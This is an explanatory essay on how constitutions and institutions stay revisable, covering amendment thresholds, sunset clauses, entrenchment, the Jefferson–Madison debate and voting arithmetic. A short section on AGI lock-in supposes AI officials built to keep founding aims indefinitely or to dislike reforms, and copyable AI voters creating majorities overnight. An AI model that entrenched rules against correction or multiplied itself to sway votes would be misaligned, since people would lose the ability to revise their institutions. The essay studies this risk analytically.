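# Designing Institutions That Stay Revisable: Amendment Rules, Sunset Clauses and Entrenchment

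## What it means for an institution to stay revisable

An institution is revisable when later decision-makers can in practice change its rules by a known procedure. Nearly all constitutions, treaties and company charters include some rule for changing their other rules. These amendment rules matter a great deal because founders make mistakes and circumstances change. Most of what scholars know about them comes from more than two centuries of experience with national constitutions. Researchers who study advanced AI have recently begun studying the same problem, because institutions run by machines might be far harder to correct than any government so far.

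The definition leaves out revolution. No legal norm can rule out a revolution, as the legal scholar Jakob Hohnerlein observes in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), but the risks are high and political actors normally avoid one. The definition also leaves out procedures that exist only on paper, such as an amendment clause that requires the consent of an assembly that no longer meets.

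### Ordinary law and entrenched law

In most democracies, parliament passes and repeals ordinary laws by simple majority. If 51 members out of 100 vote to lower the speed limit, 51 members can raise it again after the next election. Hohnerlein traces this rule to the equality of citizens, since it gives every representative's vote the same weight and lets a minority change the laws it dislikes if it later becomes the majority.

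Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. For example, Article 9 of Japan's postwar constitution commits the country never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential", and amending it takes two-thirds of each house of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, followed by a majority in a referendum. According to Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, the governing Liberal Democratic Party won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026. It can therefore approve a draft amendment in that house, but the amendment would still need two-thirds of the upper house and a referendum majority.

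Lawmakers entrench rules partly for stability. A more basic reason is that a rule hardly limits a lawmaker who can remove it at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Constitutionalism* explains this with an imaginary ruler, Regina, who may legislate on anything except religion. The restriction would limit her if she had to persuade two-thirds of her subjects before lifting it, but it would be odd to call it a limit if she could lift it whenever she liked.

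Entrenchment comes in degrees. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Constitutionalism* call it almost universal in modern constitutions but perhaps not strictly necessary, since some constitutional norms are statutes that a legislature can change in the ordinary way. Even a law without special protection may be very hard to change. Hohnerlein distinguishes deliberately restricting later choices from the political effect of a law that strengthens the people who promoted it. Any majority could repeal a farm subsidy, for example, but the subsidy may last for decades because it funds the lobby that defends it.

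### Formal and informal change

A formal change alters a rule's text through the prescribed procedure. For example, every few years German legislators amend the articles of their constitution that divide powers between the federation and the states. An informal change alters how a rule operates without changing its text. It can happen through reinterpretation, disuse, disobedience or replacement.

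Japan is the standard example here too. Its constitution had still not been amended 80 years after its promulgation, as Japan Today reported in *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), but what Article 9 permits has changed a good deal. Until 2014, Japanese governments held that the country could use force only in response to an attack on Japan itself. On 1 July of that year, the cabinet adopted a new reading in its *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (2014). Japan could now also use force when an attack on a close foreign partner threatened Japan's own survival and posed a clear danger to its people's fundamental rights, provided that there was no other suitable means of repelling the attack and that force stayed at the necessary minimum. The ministers presented this as an application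 of the "basic logic" of a 1972 government document. They conceded that the words of Article 9 appear to prohibit every use of force in international relations, but argued that one has to read them together with the people's right to life elsewhere in the constitution.

A written constitutional rule can remain in the document but stop binding political actors if they knowingly leave it unused for long enough. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert calls this constitutional desuetude in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*.

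Informal change helps an institution stay revisable, but only somewhat. It lets officials adapt a text when there aren't enough votes to amend it, and Hohnerlein grants that progressive interpretation makes rigid constitutions less of a problem. But interpreters can stretch a text only so far, and the final decision is usually made by judges whom voters cannot remove. Judges can also read new limits into a constitution, which legislators can then lift only by amendment. In Japan, voters could remove the elected cabinet that reinterpreted the constitution, but the cabinet acted without the two-thirds votes and the referendum that an amendment would have needed. Informal change may also reduce the demand for formal amendment. Sakaiya notes that Japanese voters broadly support the country's defence buildup but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending.

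### Two errors, and a change that nobody can undo

Any rule for changing rules can fail by letting a harmful change through or by blocking a needed one. In *The Federalist 43* (1788), an essay written to win support for the new United States Constitution, James Madison wanted to avoid both the "extreme facility which would render the Constitution too mutable" and the "extreme difficulty which might perpetuate its discovered faults". Comparative lawyers still describe the aim in much the same terms. In *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, Garoupa and Botelho (2021) describe a delicate balance between a constitution that is too easy to amend and one that is impossible to amend, and add that the right point differs from country to country.

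Which of these errors an institution risks usually depends on its amendment threshold, the share of votes or the set of bodies that must agree before a rule changes. A higher threshold shrinks the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a change by withholding consent. The American founders required nine of the thirteen states to ratify their constitution before it took effect, so it took five states to block it. Under a rule of unanimity, one state could have blocked it, and Madison thought it inexcusable to expose the whole country to the "caprice or corruption of a single member".

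Suppose a harmful change does an amount *h* of harm to a society every year, and each year there is a fixed chance *r* of reversing it. The change then lasts 1/*r* years on average, and the expected total harm is *h*/*r*. With a one-in-ten chance of reversal each year, it lasts about ten years on average; with a one-in-a-thousand chance, it lasts about a thousand. The harm from delaying a needed reform adds up in the same way. Raising the threshold for change lets fewer harmful changes through, but if repeal has to follow the same procedure, *r* also falls, so the harmful changes that do get through last longer. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the threshold sorts good proposals from bad.

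Both errors stay finite as long as *r* is above zero. The most important case for what follows is a change that removes the means of undoing it. If Regina persuades two-thirds of her subjects to let her legislate on religion, a later two-thirds vote can restore the limit. If she persuades the same two-thirds to abolish voting, they can't hold a vote to bring it back. Both proposals pass by the same procedure with the same support, so the threshold alone doesn't distinguish them. An irreversible change also doesn't have to appear in the text. A government can jail its opponents and appoint its friends to count the ballots without altering the amendment clause.

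Blocking a change can also be irreversible if the chance to make it passes. For example, a treaty that would have prevented an extinction is useless once the extinction has happened.

### Four questions to ask of any design

Debates about amendment focus mostly on thresholds, which determine only who must agree to a change. Garoupa and Botelho list many possible requirements: a supermajority in parliament, the approval of more than one chamber, several rounds of voting, a referendum, a dissolution of parliament so that voters can elect a new one, and the consent of a head of state or a specially convened assembly. Many constitutions combine several of these.

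The default when nobody acts matters just as much. Under most constitutions the existing rule continues, so those who want change must assemble a coalition. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the law's defenders must assemble one instead. In a chamber of 100 that needs 67 votes to act, 34 members can usually preserve an old rule by blocking its repeal, but under a sunset clause the same number can end it by blocking its renewal.

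Revisability also depends on who may alter the change rule itself. If a simple majority can repeal a two-thirds requirement, the requirement gives little protection, because that majority can repeal it first and then do as it pleases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether Regina's subjects would need two-thirds to abolish their two-thirds rule or could drop it at will. If ultimate authority rests with the people, and no authority can bind itself, then the rule lasts only as long as the people want it to. But this argument is about legitimacy, and it doesn't give a frustrated majority a procedure to follow.

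The remaining question is who enforces the result. Bishop Hoadly told the English king in a 1717 sermon that whoever has final authority to interpret the laws is "truly the Law-giver". Most countries give this task to independent courts, but some do not. New Zealand's courts may not strike down legislation for exceeding constitutional limits. Hohnerlein describes a similar arrangement in the Netherlands, where no court may refuse to apply a statute on constitutional grounds, but the State Council gives an opinion on bills before they pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses New Zealand to answer Hoadly, arguing that a rule can bind a legislature that interprets it for itself, because what the rule requires can differ from what the legislature believes it requires. Such legislatures mostly behave responsibly.

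The answer is sound, but for revisability, what officials do matters more than what the rule means. They enforce the limits on change and also put lawful changes into effect. An amendment that passes with every required vote changes nothing if the people who control armed force and public money ignore it. Hohnerlein suggests that political actors normally comply either because they feel some moral obligation or because they expect others to comply, so the system ultimately depends on the habits of many people.

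### AGI and lock-in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use nearly the same definition in *AGI and Lock-in* and leave aside machines far more intelligent than people, because their argument does not depend on them.

Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. Finnveden and colleagues define it by what a well-informed observer could predict. Before the event, the observer would be unsure how the feature will turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller range of outcomes remains likely. Human extinction is one of their examples. They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), which says that lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation's future almost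 impossible to change.

The two definitions give different results for a society that holds free elections forever and whose voters, having thought hard about slavery, never want it back. Abolition is locked in under the predictive definition but not under Ord's, because the voters could reverse it. Finnveden and colleagues avoid talk of ability because it is often unclear who has which options. For example, if engineers build an AI official to dislike a certain reform, it is unclear whether the official is unable to adopt it or merely unwilling. They acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who remain open to changing their minds. Revisability concerns what people are able to do, so it is closer to Ord's idea, and an institution can stay fully revisable even if some of its features never change.

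Formal procedures for revising institutions may matter more after AGI, because in the past much of the correction came from outside them. Rulers died, subordinates rebelled, foreign powers intervened, and new technologies favoured new values. AI systems that reliably kept their goals would not age or rebel, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that they could hold an institution to its founding aims for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to speed up technological and political change so much that people might want very stable arrangements just to live out their own lives safely. If so, people founding such institutions would be working in a hurry, with almost no experience of the world they were making rules for, and later generations might have to rely on a formal procedure to correct the founders' mistakes.

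### The price of staying open

A procedure that lets people repeal bad rules also lets them repeal good ones, and a group that wants permanent power will look first at how to amend the rules. In *Federalist No. 49*, Madison wrote that a constitutional road to the decision of the people should be "marked out and kept open", but he argued against using it often because he feared that passion would take the place of reason.

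Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming locked in, and that it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would entrench the processes by which it can change but leave the results open. Hohnerlein reaches a compatible view from constitutional theory, arguing that guarantees of the democratic process and of respect for individuals have a better claim to entrenchment than cultural traditions or economic policy, no matter how broad the consensus behind those was at the founding.

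The endorsed channels can themselves be corrupted. Voters can be deceived, and a body charged with moral reflection can fill up with people who already agree. Protecting the channels requires guardians, whose powers must also be limited and open to correction. Designers can defer this problem, for instance by dividing the guardians' powers among several bodies, but each added safeguard is another rule that may be mistaken.

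## Jefferson's argument that laws should expire with each generation

The best-known case for temporary laws is a letter that Thomas Jefferson wrote on 6 September 1789 in Paris, where he was the American minister. The United States Constitution had been in force for six months, and the French were drafting their own. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind the next, and calculated that every constitution and law lapses after 19 years. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, traces the question of whether one generation can bind another to conversations about the new Constitution that Jefferson had in Paris with Lafayette and Thomas Paine in 1788.

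### From one landholder to a whole nation

Jefferson starts from a premise he calls self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and keep what it yields without owning it, as a tenant for life may sell an estate's harvest but not the estate. He argues that when a landholder dies, the land returns to society, and his heirs receive it only because society's laws give it to them. A landholder therefore has no natural right to burden the land with debts that remain after his death. If he did, he could spend in his lifetime what the land would yield to several later generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

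Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the idea that one generation cannot bind the next a cliché by Jefferson's day, though an important one. John Locke had written a century earlier that a father "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity" (quoted in *Secure the blessing of liberty to our posterity*). Jefferson's contribution was to apply the principle to whole nations and calculate when their laws should expire.

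Jefferson extends his argument from individuals to nations by claiming that a society has no rights beyond those of its individual members. If no individual can bind successors, all of them together can't either. A nation's creditors are worse placed than an individual's. When one person dies, the surviving society may pass a law that gives the estate to the creditors, but when a whole generation has died, no higher authority can give its country to its creditors. Jefferson imagines Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoese bankers, paying no interest for 19 years, and promising that its successors would then pay 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. (This is about what 5 per cent a year comes to when 19 years of compounded interest are added to the original loan.) The borrowers spend the money on food and drink, and Jefferson thinks their successors owe nothing.

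Jefferson then extends his conclusion from debts to laws. He argues that governments govern only persons and property, and that the living are masters of both, so laws expire with the generation that made them. Enforcing a law for longer, he writes, is "an act of force, and not of right". This is the weakest step in the letter, because a law that later people can repeal may not burden them, whereas a debt takes their wealth whether they like it or not.

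### Why 34 years becomes 19

To fix the date, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members were all born on the same day, came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. He chose 34 because it was the average remaining life of a 21-year-old in the mortality tables. Such a generation could bind itself for 34 years at age 21, for 33 at 22, and for only one at 54.

In a real society people come of age and die every day, so no generation hands over to the next on a particular date. Jefferson therefore holds that an act of the public stays valid until more than half of the adults alive when it passed are dead. This takes less than 34 years because most of those adults were already well past 21 when the act passed.

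Jefferson calculated the length of a generation from the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at 23,994 deaths. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. It would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

Editions of the letter differ on one number. Julian Boyd's scholarly text has 18,675 people coming of age each year, with the 8 in brackets, while the reprint *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* has 10,675. Only the smaller number fits Jefferson's totals. They leave 269,286 people under 21, or about 12,800 for each year of age, and in the society he describes there can't be more 21-year-olds than children of any younger age. Boyd's text is more reliable on the wording. It says the predecessors' laws "extinguished then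 in their natural course", meaning that they died out. The reprint has "them" instead of "then", which wrongly gives the verb an object. Both texts have the same figure of 19 years.

With the *United States Life Tables, 2024*, by Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), Jefferson's 19 years become 30, or about 31 if adulthood starts at 18. This calculation assumes, as his did, constant births and death rates and no migration. With 100,000 births a year, the table implies 5,812,874 people over 21. After *t* years, the survivors from that group are the people older than 21 + *t*. About half the group is left after 30 years, when the survivors are the 2,907,925 people over 51. The average 21-year-old now has 58.8 years left instead of 34.

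The true American figure would differ a little, because births, migration and death rates do change. But it would be nowhere near the 20 years that the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who defends Jefferson's proposal, gives as the modern equivalent, according to Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*

### Why a power to repeal is not enough

Jefferson expected the reply that later generations can repeal any law they dislike, which leaves them as free as if it had expired. His first answer was that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent to expiry already admits that later generations have a right to be free of the law. Otsuka develops this point with an example, which Agmon reports. A foreign country declares that its laws apply in the United States but lets Americans repeal them by majority vote. Americans would still say that those laws had no authority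 over them.

The second answer is practical, and it matters more for institutional design. The power to repeal a law would be equivalent to an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment", which Jefferson thought no form of government allowed. He argued that the people can't assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. Every legislative proposal also has to pass various checks. These obstacles protect an existing law from repeal, but if the law expires, its supporters have to overcome them to renew it. Jefferson therefore concluded that a temporary law is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

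Jefferson's argument depends on what happens when a law lapses. A family whose tax exemption expires starts paying tax, but if the law of property expires, nobody is sure who owns what. James Madison focused on cases like property law.

### Madison's three classes of public acts

Jefferson did not send the letter until January, and Madison answered on 4 February 1790, a few days after receiving it. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he called the idea "a great one" and divided public acts into constitutions, laws containing commitments that the legislature may not revoke at will, and ordinary laws.

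Madison raised three worries about an expiring constitution. A government so often revised would lose the respect that comes with age, periodic revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and a government that needed a positive act of society to survive each deadline might leave the country with no government at all. He called this last danger an "interregnum". (Conner's transcription mistakenly has "interrogation".) The first two worries are forecasts, and later writers still disagree about them. Agmon reports that Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli predicts turmoil before every re-enactment, while Otsuka replies that the British and Israeli parliaments can already change basic laws by simple majority and seldom make drastic use of the power. Otsuka's examples suggest that laws that are easy to change need not change constantly. But they don't answer the worry about an interregnum,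 because British law stays in force when Parliament does nothing. That objection succeeds against automatic expiry, at least for the rules that determine who may govern.

The second class includes public debts, for which Madison attacked the first premise. He argued that the living may inherit the earth in its natural state, but they also inherit roads, cleared fields and a country that earlier people defended. These improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". Jefferson had used the example of a loan spent on feasting. Madison replied that a loan could also fund a war to repel a conquest, which may protect many generations and take more than 19 years to pay off.

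This objection defeats the claim that later generations never owe anything. But Madison himself limited it: the living should not owe more than the dead advanced to them, and he doubted that many of the burdens on nations would pass that test. The objection is also harder to apply to constitutions than to debts. People who use an inherited bridge may owe something towards its cost, but it hardly follows that they must keep its builders' voting rules.

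Madison thought the practical objections to letting ordinary laws expire were very strong. Unless legislators renewed everything in time, most property rights would become "absolutely defunct", and those who wanted to revive the old distribution would fight those who wanted a new one. The mere possibility of a lapse would discourage steady work and lower the value of property as each deadline approached. It would also favour the shrewder and more enterprising part of society over the rest. Jefferson had argued that checks and factions make repeal an unreliable protection against oppression, and Madison replied that they would also make renewal an unreliable protection against anarchy.

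Whether a law should expire depends on whether it would do more harm for a bad law to persist or for a useful one to lapse. Jefferson's case for expiry is persuasive for monopolies, hereditary offices and privileges, which are among his own examples, but Madison's objections are persuasive for property and courts.

### Tacit consent

Madison's remedy was the doctrine of tacit assent, which holds that people who live under established laws and don't object may be taken to agree to them. A law can then outlive its makers without anyone re-enacting it.

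A law's survival, which Madison took as a sign of assent, shows what people want only where they can object easily and effectively. If repealing a rule takes two-thirds of the vote and 60 per cent of citizens want it gone, the rule survives, and under Madison's doctrine those citizens have assented to it. Agmon adds that staying in a country is poor evidence of consent when most people lack the means to leave. Otsuka would infer consent from residence only if there were a wide choice of political societies, enough resources for everyone to move between them, and an international body to maintain those conditions, in which case Jefferson's votes would be unnecessary.

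Madison pointed out that Jefferson's argument also depends on tacit consent. The 19-year rule assumes that a majority may bind a minority, and Madison could find no basis for this in the law of nature. He argued that majority rule rests on an agreement that must originally have been unanimous. Unless people who come of age later accept that agreement tacitly, each of them must accept it expressly, or the whole society must pass every law again unanimously whenever new members join.

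Agmon criticizes the same weakness on different grounds. Anyone who turns 21 the year after a vote must wait 18 years for the next one, and he calls those left waiting a lost generation. In Jefferson's constant population, people who come of age between votes make up half of all adults by the end of the term. More frequent votes would shrink this group but increase whatever instability the votes cause. Agmon also argues that people can vote without consenting, as when a Palestinian citizen of Israel votes to protect his interests without accepting the state's authority over him.

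Madison's counter-attack succeeds as far as consent goes, since neither scheme obtains the agreement of every person it governs.

Only Jefferson's practical argument about obstacles remains, and it doesn't depend on consent. Agmon leaves room for this argument, since he rejects periodic re-enactment only as a way of making states legitimate. Madison said he would be glad to see the principle announced as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from imposing unjust burdens on its successors.

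### Revision in place of expiry

Jefferson returned to the subject at 73, when a Virginian reformer asked for his views on the state's constitution. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval (1816)*, he kept the 19-year period but dropped the claim that laws expire at the end of it. He proposed that Virginia's constitution provide "a solemn opportunity" to revise it every 19 or 20 years, so that each generation could hand it on "with periodical repairs". Some American states later adopted periodic votes on whether to hold a convention.

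The change avoids the interregnum Madison objected to, because the old constitution stays in force while people decide what to do with it. But the obstacles Jefferson listed in 1789 then protect the old text again. To reduce one of them, the difficulty of assembling the people, he proposed dividing counties into wards small enough for every citizen to attend meetings. Each ward would hold a yes-or-no vote on a constitutional question and send the result to higher authorities.

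*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to “Henry Tompkinson” (Samuel Kercheval)* is also more cautious in tone. Jefferson says he is no advocate of "frequent and untried changes" and would rather put up with moderate imperfections. But he argues that institutions must keep pace with discoveries and opinions, and he compares a society under its ancestors' rules to a man made to wear the coat that fitted him as a boy. He still holds that each generation is "as independant of the one preceding" as that generation was of its own predecessors.

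### Can a people tie itself to the mast?

Twentieth-century theorists defended Madison's side with a different argument. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster studied precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will make him steer onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. By analogy, a people adopts a constitution while it is calm to restrict its own later choices.

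Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a convention that pre-empts later consent, and why a minority should be able to block amendments. He answers largely that constitutional rules enable as well as restrict, like the rules of grammar, without which nobody could say anything. A people can't make decisions until some rule settles who votes and how votes are counted, and a generation that inherits such rules can spend its time on other questions. In *Can Constitutions Think?*, Holmes adds that a constitution should assign power clearly, since voters can't hold anyone accountable without knowing who decided.

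Holmes also points out that Jefferson considers only two generations when there are at least three. A rule that the first generation imposes on the second may stop the second from enslaving the third. This is a strong reply to Jefferson, and it applies directly to changes that nobody can undo. But it only supports protecting later people's power to choose, which doesn't justify entrenching a tax rate. The comparison with grammar gives no reason for a high amendment threshold either, because any clear amendment rule, including a simple majority, enables people to decide.

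Elster came to doubt the analogy between a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that constitution-makers are often trying to bind other people, such as political opponents or successors, and that a society is not a single person with one will. Jefferson's arithmetic illustrates the second point, since after 30 years most of the people bound by a constitution had no part in making it. The analogy also fits a permanent constitution poorly because Ulysses expected his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the island.

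Jeremy Waldron's objection to treating constitutional rights as precommitments, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), would hold even if nobody ever died. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would distort his later wishes, but citizens who later want to change a constitutional right may simply have changed their minds after thinking about it. Waldron imagines Bridget, who settles on a religious faith after long uncertainty, locks up her theological library and gives a friend the keys, telling the friend never to return them. Months later she has new doubts and asks for the keys. A friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument that Bridget is still having with herself. Waldron adds that a constitution, unlike Ulysses' rope, has to be interpreted by judges, so the people have handed the decision to someone else.

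Waldron's objection is hard to answer for most disputed rights, because designers can't tell a lapse of judgement from a change of mind. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty. If Bridget's friend waits a month before returning the keys, a passing mood may fade, but a settled view will still prevail. The objection is also weaker against rules that keep later choice possible. Citizens disagree about voting rules too, but if they abolish elections and then change their minds, they can no longer vote to reverse the decision.

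### If people stopped dying

The Kercheval letter describes the end of a term both as the point when most of the old adults are dead and as the point when "a new majority" has taken their place. In a population of constant size, these happen together. If people stopped dying, births could still create a new majority while the old adults were alive.

If deaths ceased in the American example but 98,879 people still turned 21 every year, newcomers would take 58.8 years to equal the original 5,812,874 adults in number. The electorate would then have doubled, so the next new majority would take about 118 years to form, and the one after that about 235. If births also stopped, no new majority would ever form.

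Jefferson's moral argument would also be weaker. He objected to government by the dead, and founders who were still alive could say they were governing themselves. Younger people whom they outvoted would have the same complaint as any minority, though they might have it for a very long time. His practical argument would be stronger, because the people who obstruct repeal to serve a faction or private interest would never retire.

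A different problem arises if citizens still die but officials don't, as with the AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues expect could hold an institution to its founding aims. A new majority of citizens would still form on schedule, but the same officials would be in charge. If those officials could also vote and be copied, whoever controlled the copying could create a new majority overnight.

A fixed term can still be useful in such a world, but its length needs another justification. Jefferson offers one in the Kercheval letter, where he argues that institutions must keep pace with new discoveries and changed circumstances. The length should then depend on how quickly a society learns that its rules are wrong, which may take far less than a generation.

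## How amendment thresholds work

Few constitutions expire, so most last until enough people agree to change them. An amendment threshold has four parts: the body that votes, the share of that body that must agree, the number of bodies that vote in turn, and the delay between steps.

### Two-thirds of what?

The most common legislative threshold for amending a constitution is two-thirds, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014). *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a guide for constitution drafters, calls the usual figures somewhat arbitrary, since 65 or 70 per cent would work as well. These thresholds are meant to make a government with an ordinary majority negotiate with the opposition.

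A threshold can be harder to meet when it is a fraction of all members rather than of votes cast. Böckenförde imagines a parliament of 100 in which 60 members support an amendment, 20 oppose it and 20 abstain. The supporters have three-quarters of the votes cast, so they win if the rule requires two-thirds of votes cast. If it requires two-thirds of all members, they need 67 votes and lose. An abstention then has the same effect as a vote against, and opponents can win by staying away. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in of South Korea proposed letting presidents serve two four-year terms instead of one five-year term. Only 114 of 288 legislators voted, and the amendment failed (Tsebelis 2025, *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*).

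A rule that counts only votes cast lets a small group amend the constitution on a day when few members attend. India therefore requires two-thirds of the votes cast and also a majority of the whole house. Norway requires two-thirds of the 169 members of its parliament, the Storting, to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree (Storting, *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution*, 2026). If only the minimum of 113 members attended, 76 of them, or 45 per cent of the full membership, could in principle amend the constitution. Referendums raise the same problem. Voters in Botswana approved several amendments in 2001 on a turnout of less than 5 per cent.

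### More bodies and more time

A second voting body matters most when different people control the two bodies. The Czech Republic requires a three-fifths majority in both chambers to amend its constitution. After the European Union restricted sales of semi-automatic firearms in 2016, the Czech lower house voted overwhelmingly for a constitutional right to use guns in defence of the state against terrorism. The proposal fell seven votes short in the Senate, where the Social Democrats had held 25 of the 81 seats in 2016. That delayed the change by a few years, until voters replaced the senators who were blocking it. By 2021 the Social Democrats held three seats, and a second attempt passed both chambers.

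Some constitutions, such as those of Estonia, Italy and Jamaica, build in delay by requiring parliament to pass an amendment twice, usually about three months apart. Others require a general election between the two votes, which gives voters a say but can block a reform that most parties will later want. In 1965, Belgium's parliament took the first vote on a plan to ease tensions between French and Dutch speakers. The governing coalition then lost its supermajority in the election, and its new members opposed the plan, so the second vote never took place. Parliament did not pass a major reform until December 1970.

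The order of the votes can matter too. A Greek amendment needs a simple majority in one parliament and three-fifths in the next, or the reverse. If the first parliament approves a proposal by three-fifths, the next can settle the final text by simple majority, so a party that expects to lose the coming election has a reason to withhold the three-fifths majority. Tsebelis describes how a left-wing government began a revision that a right-wing majority finished after the 2019 election, leaving out several of the left's proposals.

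### A council of nine

A small calculation shows what the share does. Suppose a council of nine votes on proposals to change its rules. Each member independently backs a good change with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.4. If a change needs *m* votes and each member backs it with probability *p*, it passes with probability

P = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), summed over *k* from *m* to 9,

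where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine.

| Votes needed | Good change passes | Bad change passes | Bad change passes at least once in 20 yearly attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 27% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 73% | 10% | 88% |
| 7 | 46% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.4% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six stops more than half of the bad changes that used to pass, and less than a fifth of the good ones. Raising it to eight stops nearly all the bad changes, but also four out of five good ones.

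The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and passing a bad change does as much harm as blocking a good one, five votes is best and six is a close second. The best threshold rises to seven if passing a bad change does five times as much harm as blocking a good one, and to eight if it does twenty times as much.

The last column matters for changes that nobody can undo, such as abolishing the council, because they need to pass only once. Under the six-vote rule, a bad change has about a 10 per cent chance of passing in any one year, but its supporters can try again. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9006^20, or about 0.12, so the chance that it passes at least once is about 0.88.

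Good changes can also be proposed again after they fail. Under the eight-vote rule, a good change proposed every year takes about five years to pass on average and has a 99 per cent chance of passing within 20. A high threshold therefore mostly delays reforms that can wait, while it cuts the 20-year risk of an irreversible mistake from 88 to 7 per cent. This is a good argument for reserving very high thresholds for irreversible changes, but it is much weaker when the good change is urgent.

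### What the independence assumption hides

The Marquis de Condorcet made the same assumption in 1785, in a statistical argument for democracy. As *Aggregating Information by Voting* summarises it, the better of two policies will almost surely win a majority if many people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 99 members instead of nine, and the same odds for each, a simple majority would pass nearly every good change and only about 2 per cent of the bad ones, so there would be little reason to require a larger majority.

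Real legislators' judgments are correlated, because they belong to parties, read the same news and depend on the same donors. Suppose the nine members form a party of five and a party of four, and each party votes as a block, with the same chance of backing a good or bad change as a single member had before. Under a five-vote rule the larger party decides alone, and it passes 70 per cent of good changes and 40 per cent of bad ones. A six-vote rule requires both parties, which lowers the figures to 49 and 16 per cent. Raising the threshold further, even to nine, makes no difference because the same two parties still have to agree. A threshold's effect in practice depends on how many separate groups must agree, which the fraction written in the rule indicates only roughly.

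The 88 per cent figure also depends on members deciding afresh every year. If the same nine people hold the same views for 20 years, a proposal that fails once will keep failing, and its chance of passing stays at 10 per cent. Real councils fall somewhere in between, since elections replace some members and campaigners persuade others. Supporters can also wait for an emergency or a landslide election, which may give them far better odds than an average year.

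Requiring approval from separate bodies can restore some of the missing independence. Two councils of nine that must both approve a change, each by at least five votes, would pass 81 per cent of good changes and 7 per cent of bad ones, which is better on both counts than one council that needs six votes. That advantage disappears if one party controls both councils.

The model also treats proposals as fixed. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that a voting rule affects which proposal people vote on, as well as whether it passes. A proposer who needs eight votes has to write something that eight members might accept, so some bad changes never reach a vote and others are made milder before they do.

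### Buchanan and Tullock's two curves

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered the threshold from the position of one person who must choose a voting rule without knowing who will win later votes. Their analysis, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), is based on two curves.

The first curve shows external costs, the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. These costs are highest when any single member can act for the group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which anyone can order repairs to their own street and all property owners share the bill. Each resident gets the whole benefit of an order but pays only a fraction of its cost, so the town spends far too much on roads. The expected harm falls as more people must agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because everyone can veto whatever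 would hurt them.

The second curve shows decision-making costs, the time and effort needed to reach agreement. These rise slowly at first as the required majority grows, because if one member of a possible majority asks too much, the others can turn to somebody else. They lose that option near unanimity, when every voter's consent becomes essential and each can hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock thought bargaining costs in a large group might then approach infinity, if they include the good bargains that people never make.

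The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it differs from subject to subject. People fear losing their property more than they fear a badly run school, so a rational person would accept slow and difficult decisions about property rights in return for something close to a veto. Constitutions sometimes vary the threshold by subject. In Mauritius, extending parliament's term beyond five years requires a unanimous legislature and three-quarters of the votes in a referendum, according to Böckenförde.

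In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that only decision-making costs can justify departing from unanimity. This is much less convincing for amendments than for new taxes. Under unanimity nobody can impose a new harm on anyone else, but a person harmed by the existing constitution cannot get it changed unless everyone who benefits from it consents. In the model, that harm appears only as a failure to reach a bargain, even though it is the largest cost of all for a slave under a constitution that protects slavery.

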